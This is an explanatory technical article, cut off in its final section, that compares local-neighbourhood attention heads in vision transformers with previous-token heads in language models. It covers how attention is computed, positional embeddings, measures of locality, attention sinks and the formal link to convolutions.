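# Local-neighbourhood heads in vision transformers and previous-token heads in language models: how far the parallel goes

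## What are local heads in vision transformers and previous-token heads in language models?

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a sequence of vectors and updates them layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost all large language models now use some version of it. A vision transformer applies the same design to images. It cuts an image into small square patches and treats each patch as a language model treats a word or a piece of a word. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) describes the two kinds of model as working almost identically.

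In both vision transformers and language models, attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions in the sequence and copies in a weighted mix of their information. In many heads the weights change with the content, but some heads follow a much simpler rule. A previous-token head in a language model reads, at every position, from the token just before. A local head in a vision transformer reads mostly from nearby patches, and some local heads favour one direction, such as the patch to the right. These heads look alike in maps of attention weights, but that similarity does not show whether the two kinds of model develop the pattern in the same way or use it for the same purpose.

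### One attention head, step by step

Each position *i* in the sequence has a running vector $x_i$, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query $q_i = x_iW_Q$, a key $k_i = x_iW_K$ and a value $v_i = x_iW_V$. The query belongs to the position that is reading, the key and the value to a position it may read from. The rest of the calculation is

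$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O .$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at *i* matches the key at *j*. The number of entries in each query and key vector is *d*, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values using these weights. A fourth learned matrix, $W_O$, then converts the result back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds it to $x_i$.

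Take the three tokens *the*, *cat*, *sat*, with invented numbers and *d* = 4, so the divisor is 2. Suppose the query at *sat* is (2, 1, 0, 0).

| Key position | Key | Dot product with the query | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| *cat* | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 |
| *sat* | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 |

If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the mix is about (0.16, 0.96), which is close to the value at *cat*. The head therefore behaves like a previous-token head at this position.

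The softmax depends only on differences between scores, and it magnifies them. If *cat* scores 2 points higher than *sat*, it gets more than seven times the weight. A head still needs a large lead to read from one place alone. If the competitors all have equal scores, putting 99 per cent of the weight on one place requires a lead of about 5.3 over two competitors and about 9.9 over 195, the usual number for a patch in an image.

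In this formula, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ alone set the attention weights, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ alone set what the head moves given those weights. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, follow common practice in calling these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds up their outputs. ViT-Base, the standard mid-sized vision transformer, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. So does GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers have studied closely.

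### From text and images to sequences

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a learned vector for each. Text is already a sequence, so the vectors follow the order of the text.

An image needs more preparation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the vision transformer, divides a picture of *H* × *W* pixels into patches of *P* × *P* pixels, which gives *HW*/*P*² patches. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels with patches of 16 × 16 becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into one vector. The model then arranges the vectors in a sequence, row by row from the top left to the bottom right.

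This flattening does not preserve distances between patches. The patch to the right of a given patch comes one step later in the sequence, but the one directly below the given patch comes 14 steps later. The last patch of a row and the first patch of the next are adjacent in the sequence but lie at opposite edges of the image. The displacement from query to key, called the offset, is therefore one signed number in text and a pair (rows, columns) in an image. A previous-token head has offset −1. A head that attends to the patch to the right has offset (0, +1), which matches a step of +1 in the flattened sequence except at the end of a row.

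Most vision transformers add an extra vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence. It does not correspond to any part of the image. It starts with the same learned values for every image and gathers information from the patches through the layers, and the model predicts a label from its final vector. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the idea from text models and found that averaging the patch vectors instead works about as well with the right learning rate. Because the class token has no position in the grid, no patch is to its right or left, so only the patches can show a directional pattern.

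### How a head can tell where things are

The attention formula does not take position into account. The indices *i* and *j* only identify which vectors go into the sum. Shuffling the input vectors of an unmasked attention layer therefore gives the same outputs in the shuffled order. Without positional embeddings, both occurrences of *the* in *the cat saw the dog* start with the same vector and so have the same key. A first-layer head attending from *dog* must give them equal weight, although only the second comes directly before *dog*. In a toy experiment from the blog post *Sparse attention 4*, a small model could not learn to pick out the previous token without positional embeddings, but learned to do so reasonably well with them.

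How much a whole model loses without positional information depends on its task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a vision transformer with no such information. On a test in which a linear classifier learns ImageNet's categories from five examples each, it scored 61.4 per cent, against 64.2 per cent for the standard version. Naming the main object in a photograph evidently requires little knowledge of layout. But such a model cannot have a head that reads the right-hand patch whatever the picture shows, because it has no information about where each patch is.

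The older remedy is the absolute positional embedding, a vector for each position that the model adds to the token or patch once, at the input. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sine and cosine waves of different lengths. Each sine–cosine pair acts like a clock hand that turns by the same angle for every move of *k* positions, wherever the move begins. They chose the waves because they hypothesized that this regularity would make it easy for a head to attend by offset. They also tried learned vectors, and translation quality was nearly the same.

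Dosovitskiy and colleagues also use a learned table, with one vector per place in the flattened sequence. At the start of training, these vectors contain no information about the original grid of patches. By the end, nearby patches have similar embeddings, and so do patches that share a row or a column. Giving the model separate row and column embeddings from the outset brought no improvement (64.0 per cent on the same test).

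The newer remedy is rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). RoPE rotates the query and the key inside each head, without adding anything to the input. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If one pair turns 30° per step, a query at position 5 turns 150° and a key at position 4 turns 120°, a difference of 30°. The difference is the same at positions 105 and 104. In the notation of *RoVE* (2026), which extends the method to values, the score becomes $q_i^{\top}R_{j-i}k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where the rotation *R* depends only on the offset *j* − *i*. The score still depends on the content of the two tokens, through *q* and *k*. Different pairs turn at different speeds, so some separate adjacent tokens sharply and others change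 only over long stretches of text.

RoPE is common in language models, including Meta's LLaMA family (*ComRoPE*, 2025). Images need a version with two coordinates. *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (2024) describes the simplest, called axial, in which half of the pairs of numbers rotate with the horizontal position and half with the vertical. Diagonal directions are hard to represent this way because no pair responds to both coordinates. The same paper proposes a mixed version, in which the model learns a combination of horizontal and vertical rotation speeds for each pair.

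### The causal mask

A language model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token when it makes the prediction, so its attention uses a causal mask. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The softmax then gives those positions a weight of exactly zero, and the remaining weights sum to 1. Attention without such a mask is bidirectional, which means every position can attend to every other.

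In the three-token example, the mask can change which token the head attends to most, even with the same queries and keys. Suppose the scores at *cat* are 2 for *the*, 0 for *cat* itself and 4 for *sat*. With bidirectional attention, the weights are 0.12, 0.02 and 0.87, so the head attends mostly to the next token. The mask removes *sat*, which changes the weights to 0.88 for *the* and 0.12 for *cat*, so the head attends mostly to the previous token.

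The mask also supplies some positional information, because the first token can attend to one position and the hundredth to a hundred. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) notes this as the exception to the rule that plain attention loses word order.

GPT-style language models use a causal mask and standard vision transformers do not, so a comparison between them varies both the kind of data and the kind of attention. Text models can also use bidirectional attention, as BERT did in 2018. Ferrando and colleagues report in their survey that BERT has both previous-token and next-token heads.

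### One typical head of each kind

In *the cat sat on the mat*, a clean previous-token head at *cat* puts nearly all its weight on *the*, at *sat* it puts nearly all its weight on *cat*, and so on. In a grid with a row for each query and a column for each key, the weights form a bright stripe one step to the left of the diagonal. The first token has no predecessor, and the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. Real heads are rarely this clean, and many put some of their weight on other tokens.

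The closest visual counterpart to the previous-token head is the offset local head, which Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) named in *Teaching Matters*, a comparison of vision transformers from six training methods. An offset local head attends to a point or small region displaced from the query patch in a constant direction. If the offset is one patch to the right, the patch in row 5, column 8 reads mainly from row 5, column 9. The 14 patches along the right edge have no neighbour to their right, just as the first token in a text has no previous token. Walmer and colleagues found offset local heads in every model they examined, mostly with horizontal or vertical offsets.

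Other local heads are less similar to previous-token heads. A soft local head spreads its weight over the surrounding neighbourhood without preferring a direction. Walmer and colleagues point out that its output can therefore show that a feature is nearby, but not on which side. Offset local heads and previous-token heads both preserve direction, which matters a great deal in text because *dog bites man* and *man bites dog* have the same words in the same neighbourhood. Anyone who claims that "local heads" in vision match previous-token heads in language should therefore specify which local heads they mean. The usual sign of a local head, a small average distance between query and key, does not distinguish soft heads from offset ones.

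### Three levels of sameness

Two attention heads can agree in pattern, computation or use. A head's pattern is where it puts its attention weight. Its computation is how its queries and keys give that position the highest score. Its use is what later layers do with the information the head brings in.

Heads with similar attention patterns can compute them in different ways. Ferrando and colleagues describe subword joiner heads, which attend only to earlier fragments of the word that the current token belongs to. When the tokeniser splits a word in two, such a head attends from the second half to the first, as a previous-token head does. The two heads differ at the first token of the next word, because the subword joiner head follows word membership and the previous-token head follows position. Similarly, neighbouring patches in an image often look alike, so a head that matches patches by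 colour would put much of its weight close to the query without using position. To tell whether a head relies on position or content, a researcher has to change one while keeping the other fixed and check whether the attention pattern stays the same.

Two heads that share a computation may still have different uses. Since the QK and OV circuits have separate matrices, two heads could select the previous token in the same way but copy different things from it, such as its identity or its part of speech. Position also enters the two circuits differently. *RoVE* points out that in rotary models the rotation acts on the scores, while the head applies the same value matrix at every offset. A convolution, the operation at the core of older image networks, has separate weights for each offset. When an ordinary head copies information from the left, it therefore doesn't mark the direction unless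 the copied vector already contained positional information. Later layers can still treat the information as coming from the left if the head always reads from there and writes its output in a recognisable form.

Researchers have traced some of what previous-token heads do in language models. Ferrando and colleagues report that these heads help to join names that span two tokens, and that they supply information to induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. For vision transformers, Walmer and colleagues averaged attention maps over 5,000 images in *Teaching Matters*, which establishes the attention pattern well but does not show how the models use it. They argue that vision transformers need offset local heads to test whether two features sit side by side in a particular arrangement, as a convolution does automatically. The argument is plausible,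 but finding such a head in every model does not prove that the models need it. Proving that would take an experiment that disables the heads and measures what the network can no longer do.

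## Which local patterns appear in each kind of model, and are they measured alike?

Vision researchers usually describe a head by how far its attention reaches on average. Language researchers more often report how much of a head's attention weight falls on one position, such as the previous token. A head can count as local by one measure but not the other, so "local" may mean different things in papers on images and papers on text.

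### Distance, offset and weight at one offset

The usual measure in vision is attention distance, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced together with the vision transformer. It is the average distance from a query patch to the key patches, weighted by attention. If $p_i$ is the (row, column) position of patch *i* and *N* is the number of patches, a head's attention distance on one image is

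$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_j a_{ij}\,\lVert p_j - p_i\rVert .$$

Researchers then average *D* over many images. The units vary by paper. Raghu and colleagues use pixels, while Walmer and colleagues scale the grid of patches to a square with sides of length 1. In a 14 × 14 grid of 16-pixel patches, one patch is 16 pixels wide, or about 0.07 in Walmer and colleagues' units. A head that spreads its weight evenly over this grid has an attention distance of about 7.3 patches, which is a rough reference point for "global" attention.

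Attention distance ignores direction. The mean offset keeps it by averaging the displacements themselves instead of their lengths:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_j a_{ij}\,(p_j - p_i).$$

Displacements in opposite directions cancel in this average. The four invented heads below all have an attention distance of exactly 1, ignoring the edges of the image.

| Head | Where the weight goes | Attention distance | Mean offset | Largest share at one offset |
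|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-neighbour head | All on the patch to the right | 1 | (0, +1) | 1.00 |
| Four-neighbour head | A quarter each on the patches above, below, left and right | 1 | (0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Skipping head | Half on its own patch, half on the patch two to the right | 1 | (0, +1) | 0.50 |
| Own-patch head | 90% on its own patch, 10% on a patch ten away in varying directions | 1 | (0, 0) | 0.90 |

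Only the right-neighbour head resembles a previous-token head. The mean offset distinguishes it from the four-neighbour head but not from the skipping head, which never attends to the right-hand neighbour. The own-patch head doesn't attend to any neighbour, and its mean distance of 1 is an average of many distances of 0 and a few of 10.

The last column is closest to what language researchers measure. Their previous-token score is the average weight that a head puts on the token just before the query:

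$$P = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} a_{i,\,i-1}.$$

These entries form the stripe beside the main diagonal in a grid of attention weights. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also average the weights along each of the other diagonals, which gives one average per offset. They call a head slash-dominant if its weight concentrates on one diagonal.

The average can hide how the weight varies from token to token. Suppose a steady head puts 0.8 of its weight on the previous token at every position, while an on-off head puts all its weight there at 80 per cent of positions and none at the rest. Both have a previous-token score of 0.8. *WavePrune* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a head to put at least 1 − ε of its weight at the chosen offset in at least a fraction 1 − η of positions. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.25, only the on-off head qualifies.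 A rule that looks only at where the largest weight falls, and requires the same offset at 90 per cent of positions, gives the opposite result. The difference between the two heads matters for the comparison with vision because the on-off head is probably responding to content that switches it off at the other 20 per cent of positions.

Ignoring direction causes fewer problems in text because the causal mask makes every offset zero or negative. Offsets cannot cancel, so the mean offset has the same magnitude as the attention distance. A text head with an attention distance of 1 could still be a skipping head that splits its weight equally between the current token and the token two back, but it cannot be attending to tokens on both sides. Reporting only distance therefore loses more information about a vision transformer than about a GPT-style model.

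The text measure would also work on images. In the flattened sequence of 196 patches, the diagonal 14 steps after the query consists of the 182 pairs in which the key patch lies directly below the query patch. The diagonal one step after the query contains 195 pairs, of which 182 are right-hand neighbours and 13 link the end of one row to the start of the next. A perfect right-neighbour head would score 93 per cent on that diagonal, or 100 per cent if the 13 row-end pairs were excluded. Neither Raghu and colleagues nor Walmer and colleagues report such a score.

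Anyone making the comparison would have to allow for chance. A text head that spreads its weight evenly over all the tokens it can attend to has a previous-token score of about 0.06 on 64-token passages, because early tokens have few predecessors. The score falls to about 0.01 on 512-token passages, and an evenly spread head in a 196-patch image puts 0.005 of its weight on each neighbour. A score of 0.2 is thus about three times chance in the short text and about forty times chance in the image.

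### The local heads of vision transformers

Walmer and colleagues provide the most detailed description of local patterns in vision. They compared six training methods on the same network, ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with patches of 16 × 16 pixels). One version learned from image labels, and another, CLIP, from captions. DINO and MoCo-v3 learned without labels by comparing altered versions of images. MAE and BEiT learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. They tested the models on 5,000 images, 100 from each of 50 ImageNet categories.

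For each head, the researchers took the attention map of every patch in every image, shifted it to put the query patch in the centre, and averaged the results. Without the shift, a right-neighbour head would produce a blur over the whole picture, since every query has a different neighbour. After the shift, all of its weight falls in the cell just right of centre. Weight that follows the content of the image falls in a different cell each time, so averaging spreads it thinly across the map, unless the matching content tends to be nearby. The averaged map therefore shows constant offsets clearly, but it is less useful for identifying what causes a soft blob around the centre. A head that spreads its weight over the neighbourhood in every image would produce much the same blob as a head that picks one similar-looking neighbour in each image.

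The maps contain four types of local head. The previous section covered soft and offset local heads. Strict local heads put almost all their weight on the query patch, and axial local heads spread their attention along the row, the column or both. A strict local head is a fixed-offset head with an offset of zero. Language models also have strict local heads. Cheng and colleagues show one in Qwen2.5-7B that concentrates its weight on the current token. Such a head moves almost no information between positions, but it can transform the information already at each position.

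An axial head that attends equally to both sides has no exact counterpart in a causal language model. A row-wise head of this kind has a mean offset of zero. It can detect that two features lie in the same row but cannot distinguish their order, so it has the same weakness as a soft head along that axis.

An appendix to the same paper extends the survey to 20 models of different sizes and patch widths. Each has many offset local heads, with different offsets, and some of the larger models also have heads with diagonal offsets. An offset of one patch spans 8 pixels in the models with the narrowest patches and 32 in those with the widest. Offset heads appear at every width, which suggests that models learn offsets in units of patches, much as a previous-token head works in units of tokens whether a token is a letter or a long word. This is an inference, since the paper does not compare the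 lengths of offsets across patch widths.

Walmer and colleagues identified these types from the averaged maps, without setting a numerical threshold, and they illustrate offset heads with one example per model. Their survey is strong evidence that such heads are widespread, but much weaker evidence of how many of a model's heads belong to each type or how much of an offset head's attention weight falls on its preferred patch.

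### Are local heads found in the early layers?

Raghu and colleagues measured attention distances over 5,000 images in models pretrained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. They found both local and global heads in the lowest layers, and only global heads in the highest. This work is the main basis for a common summary of the vision literature, that local heads sit in the early layers and global heads in the late ones. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) notes in its review of the work that the local heads appear only when a model has enough training data for its size.

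Raghu and colleagues also compared the output of subsets of first-layer heads, from the most local to the most global, with the lower layers of a ResNet, a standard convolutional network. The similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew, so local heads produce features more like those of a small convolution. The experiment cannot separate the contribution of soft heads from that of offset heads, because it sorted heads by distance alone.

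The plots in that study cover only the two lowest and the two highest layers, whereas Walmer and colleagues measured all twelve. In every model, the first layers had more global heads, and the average distance then fell to a low around layers 3 to 6. The models trained with labels, captions or image comparisons then became more global again, and their last layers had only global heads. MAE and BEiT kept shorter distances and a mixture of heads to the end. The two results are largely compatible, because plots of the two ends would not show a dip in the middle, although Walmer and colleagues present the dip as a contrast with the earlier work.

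Offset local heads are somewhat more concentrated in early layers than local heads in general. In models trained with labels, captions or image comparisons, they typically occur only in the first three to six layers, but in MAE and BEiT they also appear in deeper layers. Walmer and colleagues attribute this difference in layer order to the training method, since changing the size of the network or the patches had little effect. This makes sense because a model that reconstructs missing patches needs local detail at its output, whereas a classifier can discard it.

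The local phase shifts further still in more recent measurements. *Growing to See* (2026) examines models trained with DINOv3, a later relative of DINO. In the standard version, attention distance reaches its lowest point around layer 11 and then rises through much of the remaining network. In two versions grown in stages during pretraining, the local phase falls around layers 3 to 6. Entropy is also low in these low-distance layers. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight. It is 0 when all the weight is on one patch and about 5.3 when the weight is spread evenly over 196 patches. Low distance and low entropy together point to narrow rather than broad local attention, but they don't show whether the heads read from their own patch or from a neighbour.

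The standard and grown models in *Growing to See* share a training objective, but their attention is most local at different layers, so the layer also depends on how the network reached its final depth. Finding local heads at a particular layer number in both vision and language models is therefore weak evidence that the heads play the same role.

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) compares two small groups of heads in the second half (blocks 6 to 11) of four vision transformers. The groups differ in attention distance by 0.05 to 0.87 patches, and the paper also gives each difference as a share of the largest gap between any two heads in the same model. Dividing each difference by its share puts the largest gap at roughly 0.8 to 2.1 patches. If some heads attended only locally and others attended evenly across a 14 × 14 grid, the gap would be about 7 patches. The heads in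 these blocks therefore have rather similar reach, although we can't tell from this calculation whether that reach is short or long.

### Mean offsets in a model that reads single pixels

Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, measured mean offsets as well as distances. Their main model uses each pixel as a token and learns its positional embeddings from scratch, so its design includes no information about which pixels are neighbours. They compared it with a model that uses 2 × 2 pixel patches. On their default 28 × 28 pixel ImageNet images, the pixel model has 784 tokens and the patch model has 196.

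In the early layers, the pixel model's attention was more local than the patch model's. In the late layers, the two models had similar attention distances, which rose towards the output. The pixel model thus learned local attention without the built-in notion of neighbourhood that ordinary patches partly provide to a vision transformer.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the mean offset, which is the average distance from each query to the centre of its attention map. The pixel model had large offsets in its first layer. The researchers suggest that this layer captures long-range relationships, attending to areas that are far from the query but can still be small and focused according to the distance measure.

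That reading is hard to sustain. For any set of attention weights, if δ is the displacement from query to key and μ its weighted average,

$$\overline{\lVert \delta \rVert^2} = \lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \overline{\lVert \delta - \mu \rVert^2}.$$

The mean squared distance from the query is the squared length of the mean offset plus the spread of the attention around its own centre. Attention to a compact region far from the query therefore has a small spread but a large distance. The average length of several displacements can never be less than the length of their average, so one head cannot have a large mean offset and a small attention distance. If the plots show both in the same layer, the two values must come from different heads. Showing that a head's attention is both distant and focused would require measuring the spread, which neither attention distance nor mean offset does on its own.

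A head can also have a large offset without focusing on a displaced location. If it spreads its weight evenly over the whole image, the centre of its attention is the centre of the image for every query. The average query lies about 0.38 of the image's side from that centre, so the head has a mean offset of 0.38 although it prefers no location. Nguyen and colleagues also average only the lengths of the offsets, so their measure ignores direction. A head that reads from the right in one half of the image and from the left in the other has the same result as a head that always reads from the right. Their measurements support the claim that early attention becomes local in a pixel model, but they do not show whether the model has offset local heads in Walmer's sense, which would require a constant direction.

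### Local patterns in language models

In GPT-2 small, one can separate the effect of position on a head's attention pattern from the effect of content. GPT-2 adds a positional vector to each token at the input, so a head's key is approximately the sum of a positional part and a content part. Each attention score is then approximately the sum of a positional term and a content term, and the exponential in the softmax turns this sum into a product of two factors. The positional factor, rescaled to sum to 1 over all keys, is the head's positional kernel. In the first layer, this kernel is the pattern the head would produce if every token in the text were identical.

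In later layers, the positional part of a head's keys has to be estimated. Averaging the keys at each position over about 500 samples of web text leaves that part plus a constant, which doesn't affect the softmax. This assumes that the average content is the same at every position, which becomes less safe with depth because later layers can compute their own positional information, such as the number of the current sentence.

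The resulting kernels are of three kinds. Local kernels drop off sharply and cover roughly the last five tokens. Slowly decaying kernels favour recent tokens but extend over a long stretch of text. Uniform kernels give about the same weight to every earlier position. In the first layer, three of the twelve heads have local kernels, seven have slowly decaying ones and two have nearly uniform ones. The kernels change little from one query to another, and a local kernel keeps its shape as the query moves along the text.

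The effective token count, $1/\sum_j k_j^2$, measures the width of a kernel, where $k_j$ is the kernel's weight at position *j*. It equals *m* when the weight is even over *m* tokens. The count ignores location, so a perfect previous-token head and a head that always attends exactly 500 tokens back both have a width of 1. Attention distance measures average reach but not width, so a vision study that reports only distance and a language study that reports only width would have no measure in common.

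A previous-token head is therefore the narrow extreme of a local kernel in GPT-2. A head that spreads its weight over the last five tokens is more like a soft local head in vision, except that the causal mask removes the half of the neighbourhood that comes later. Content can also select among the positions that a kernel allows. For example, head 5 in the first layer of GPT-2 small has a nearly uniform kernel, but on real text it attends to earlier copies of the current token.

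Local kernels are most concentrated in the third and fourth layers of GPT-2 small. The second layer has more of the broad kinds, and attention in many of its heads depends mostly on their kernels and little on content. GPT-2 Medium has a similar arrangement, as does the much larger GPT-2 XL to some extent. In higher layers of GPT-2 small, several induction heads have almost uniform kernels, as expected for heads that search the whole text for a repetition.

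This order looks like the one that Walmer and colleagues found in ViT-B/16, which also has twelve layers of twelve heads. In both networks, the early layers include much broad attention, the next ones are more local, and broad attention returns later. However, these are separate studies that measured different things. The GPT-2 figures isolate the effect of position, while attention distance also reflects attention to nearby patches that a head selects for their content. The dip at layer 11 in *Growing to See* is another reason not to treat the order as a general rule.

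*Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) gives direct scores for previous-token heads in the strict sense. It studies a language model of 114 million parameters in which all the heads of a layer derive their keys and values from one short shared vector, which saves memory. Position reaches the keys by a separate route that uses RoPE. All 192 heads were scored on 50 short stories, each 64 tokens long. The three highest previous-token scores were 0.971, 0.953 and 0.948, far above the roughly 0.06 that attention spread evenly would give. These scores are averages, and a head that attended to the previous token only some of the time could hardly reach them, so these three heads must do so almost everywhere in the stories.

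S and colleagues do not give a total number of previous-token heads. They report that such heads form in layers 1 to 5, but the second-highest score in their list belongs to a head in layer 10, so that range may cover most of these heads but not all. The results also come from a single training run, and the researchers scored the model after further training on simple children's stories, so the scores and layer numbers may not apply to other models.

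The same paper also scores heads by how much attention weight they put within a window of five tokens. A previous-token head scores high, but so does a head that spreads its weight over the window. Like attention distance in vision, the window score can be used to find local heads, but not to tell which of them have a fixed offset.

A head can attend at a constant offset without being local. In Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues show heads that concentrate at offsets of −1 and −2, and others whose offsets exceed 500 tokens. The latter would count as long-range by attention distance, although they follow position as strictly as a previous-token head does. The offset local heads of vision transformers and the previous-token heads of language models are local and have a constant offset. Soft local heads are only local, and the long-offset heads in Qwen only have a constant offset. Long constant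 offsets suit an image grid poorly because many queries would have no target. On a 14 × 14 grid, a head that attends seven patches to the right has no target for half of its queries, whereas a head that attends 500 tokens back in a text of 10,000 tokens has no target for only 5 per cent.

### A head with several jobs

A head that clearly attends to the previous token may still be following a rule about content. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. Earlier work had studied the head for its role in tracking the width of a line of text, for which it attends from a newline to a previous newline. Luger, Kamath and colleagues found two further functions using HeadVis, a tool for browsing a head's attention over a wide range of texts.

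In one example, the model's tokeniser splits the years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes 1 and 776, and the head attends from 776 back to 1. In the other, the tokeniser splits a long word, *interpretability*, into *interpret* and *ability*, and the head attends from *ability* back to *interpret*. The key is the previous token in both. Someone who tested the head on a page of dates and technical terms could easily take it for a previous-token head, while someone who tested it on a document with many short lines would see a newline head.

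Luger and colleagues also examined the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where its output was strongest. A principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, separated the three jobs into distinct clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. The researchers treat this kind of analysis as a source of hypotheses, not proof, but together with the token patterns it made them fairly confident that the head performs several unrelated functions. If the head were simply following the offset −1, we would not expect the years and the split words to form separate clusters.

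When they varied the year in a fixed sentence, they found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit the examples had not shown. The two tokens were in the same positions for 1986 and 1987, so position alone cannot explain the difference.

Averages hide this kind of behaviour. Suppose that four in five of such a head's strong connections span one token and the rest span 20. The average distance is 4.8 tokens, although the head never attends at that distance. The averaged maps of Walmer and colleagues show each offset separately, so a vision head with two preferred offsets would produce two spots. But a head that read from the right-hand patch only along the edges of objects would produce a single spot to the right of centre, like a head that always read from that patch, only fainter. To rule out such selective attention, one would need to know how the weight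 varies between individual images and patches, as the *WavePrune* definition requires for text.

### Weight parked on special tokens

The softmax makes the weights for each query add up to 1, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no position holds useful information for that query. In that case, it often puts most of the weight on a position that many other queries use in the same way, called an attention sink. In language models, the sink is usually the first token of the text.

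Attention sinks can make a local head look global. For example, a text head at position 101 might put 60 per cent of its weight on the first token and 40 per cent on the previous one. Its attention distance would be 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1 = 60.4 tokens, and its previous-token score would be 0.4. Removing the first token and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 would lower the distance to 1 token and raise the score to 1. The estimates of GPT-2's kernel widths leave out the first few positions because heads in later layers often become inactive by attending to the marker at the start of the text.

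After rescaling to exclude the first token, a head that puts 99 per cent of its weight on that token and 1 per cent on the previous token would also look like a perfect previous-token head, although it may move very little information from the previous token. A fair comparison has to report the share of weight on the sink as well as how the remaining weight is distributed. S and colleagues score attention to the start token separately, and *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* does the same for the extra tokens that precede the patches.

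In vision transformers, the class token can serve as a sink, and so can register tokens, which are extra learned vectors that some models carry for this purpose. These tokens have no place in the grid, so there is no distance to them. Dropping them from the sum without rescaling the remaining weights makes a head look more local than it is, which is the opposite of the error in text. For example, a head with 60 per cent of its weight on the class token and 40 per cent spread evenly over a 14 × 14 grid would get a distance of 0.4 × 7.3, or 2.9 patches, and would look fairly local, although the correct figure for its attention to patches is 7.3.

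Excluding the special tokens does not always solve the problem, because ordinary patches can also be sinks. The blog post *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* compares the total attention received by the strongest sink with that received by the median token. The ratio reaches 110 in CLIP, where the main sink is the class token, though a few patches, which vary with the image, briefly overtake it in the middle layers. In DINOv2 the ratio reaches 292, and the sinks are four patches in the top left corner of every image. SigLIP, which is trained on images and captions as CLIP is but has no class token, has its sinks in four patches at the bottom left, and its ratio reaches 353. In DiT, an image generator, the ratio never exceeds 3.7.

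In the blog's experiment, swapping the positional embeddings of corner and central patches in DINOv2 moved the sinks to the centre. These heads therefore attend by position, but to a fixed place in the image rather than at a fixed offset from the query. In a grid of attention weights, a fixed place appears as a vertical line, because all queries attend to the same key, while a fixed offset appears as a diagonal one.

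A sink patch can have a large effect on a head's attention distance. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) reports a SigLIP head that sends about a third of each patch's attention to one patch. If such a sink lies in the corner of a 14 × 14 grid, it is about 10 patches away from the average query. A head that otherwise attends only to adjacent patches would then have an attention distance of about 4 instead of 1. The re-centred maps of Walmer and colleagues are much less sensitive to sinks, because a fixed patch lies at a different offset from every query and its weight spreads thinly over the averaged map. One would have to find and remove the sink patches before comparing the attention distance of a head in SigLIP or DINOv2 with that of a head in a language model.

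## Does one formula describe both, in one dimension and in two?

If a head's scores depend only on the offset, one equation covers text and images alike. Write *f*(δ) for the score at offset δ. Away from the edges of the input, the softmax gives each offset the same weight wherever the query is, so the head's output is

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{\delta} w(\delta)\,x_{i+\delta}\,W_VW_O, \qquad w(\delta)=\frac{e^{f(\delta)}}{\sum_{\delta'}e^{f(\delta')}} .$$

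The equation is the same for text and images, except that *i* and δ are single numbers in text and (row, column) pairs in an image. A previous-token head has *w*(−1) close to 1, and a right-neighbour head has *w*(0, +1) close to 1.

A convolution also slides one set of weights over its input. *Evolution* (2023) points out that attention takes the form of a convolution when its weights are the same for every pixel. But a single head is a limited convolution, because the softmax makes all its weights positive and every offset shares the same matrices. One head cannot subtract the left-hand patch from the right-hand one, as a simple edge detector does, but two heads can if each reads from one side and their matrices have opposite signs. The strongest formal case for a common mechanism relies on combining heads in this way.

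### One head for each cell of a filter

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that a layer of attention heads can reproduce any convolutional layer. For the pixel at position *q*, a convolution with a 3 × 3 filter computes

$$\text{Conv}(X)_q = \sum_{\delta} x_{q+\delta}\,C_\delta + b ,$$

where δ runs over the nine offsets from (−1, −1) to (+1, +1). Each offset has its own matrix $C_\delta$, and *b* is a constant vector.

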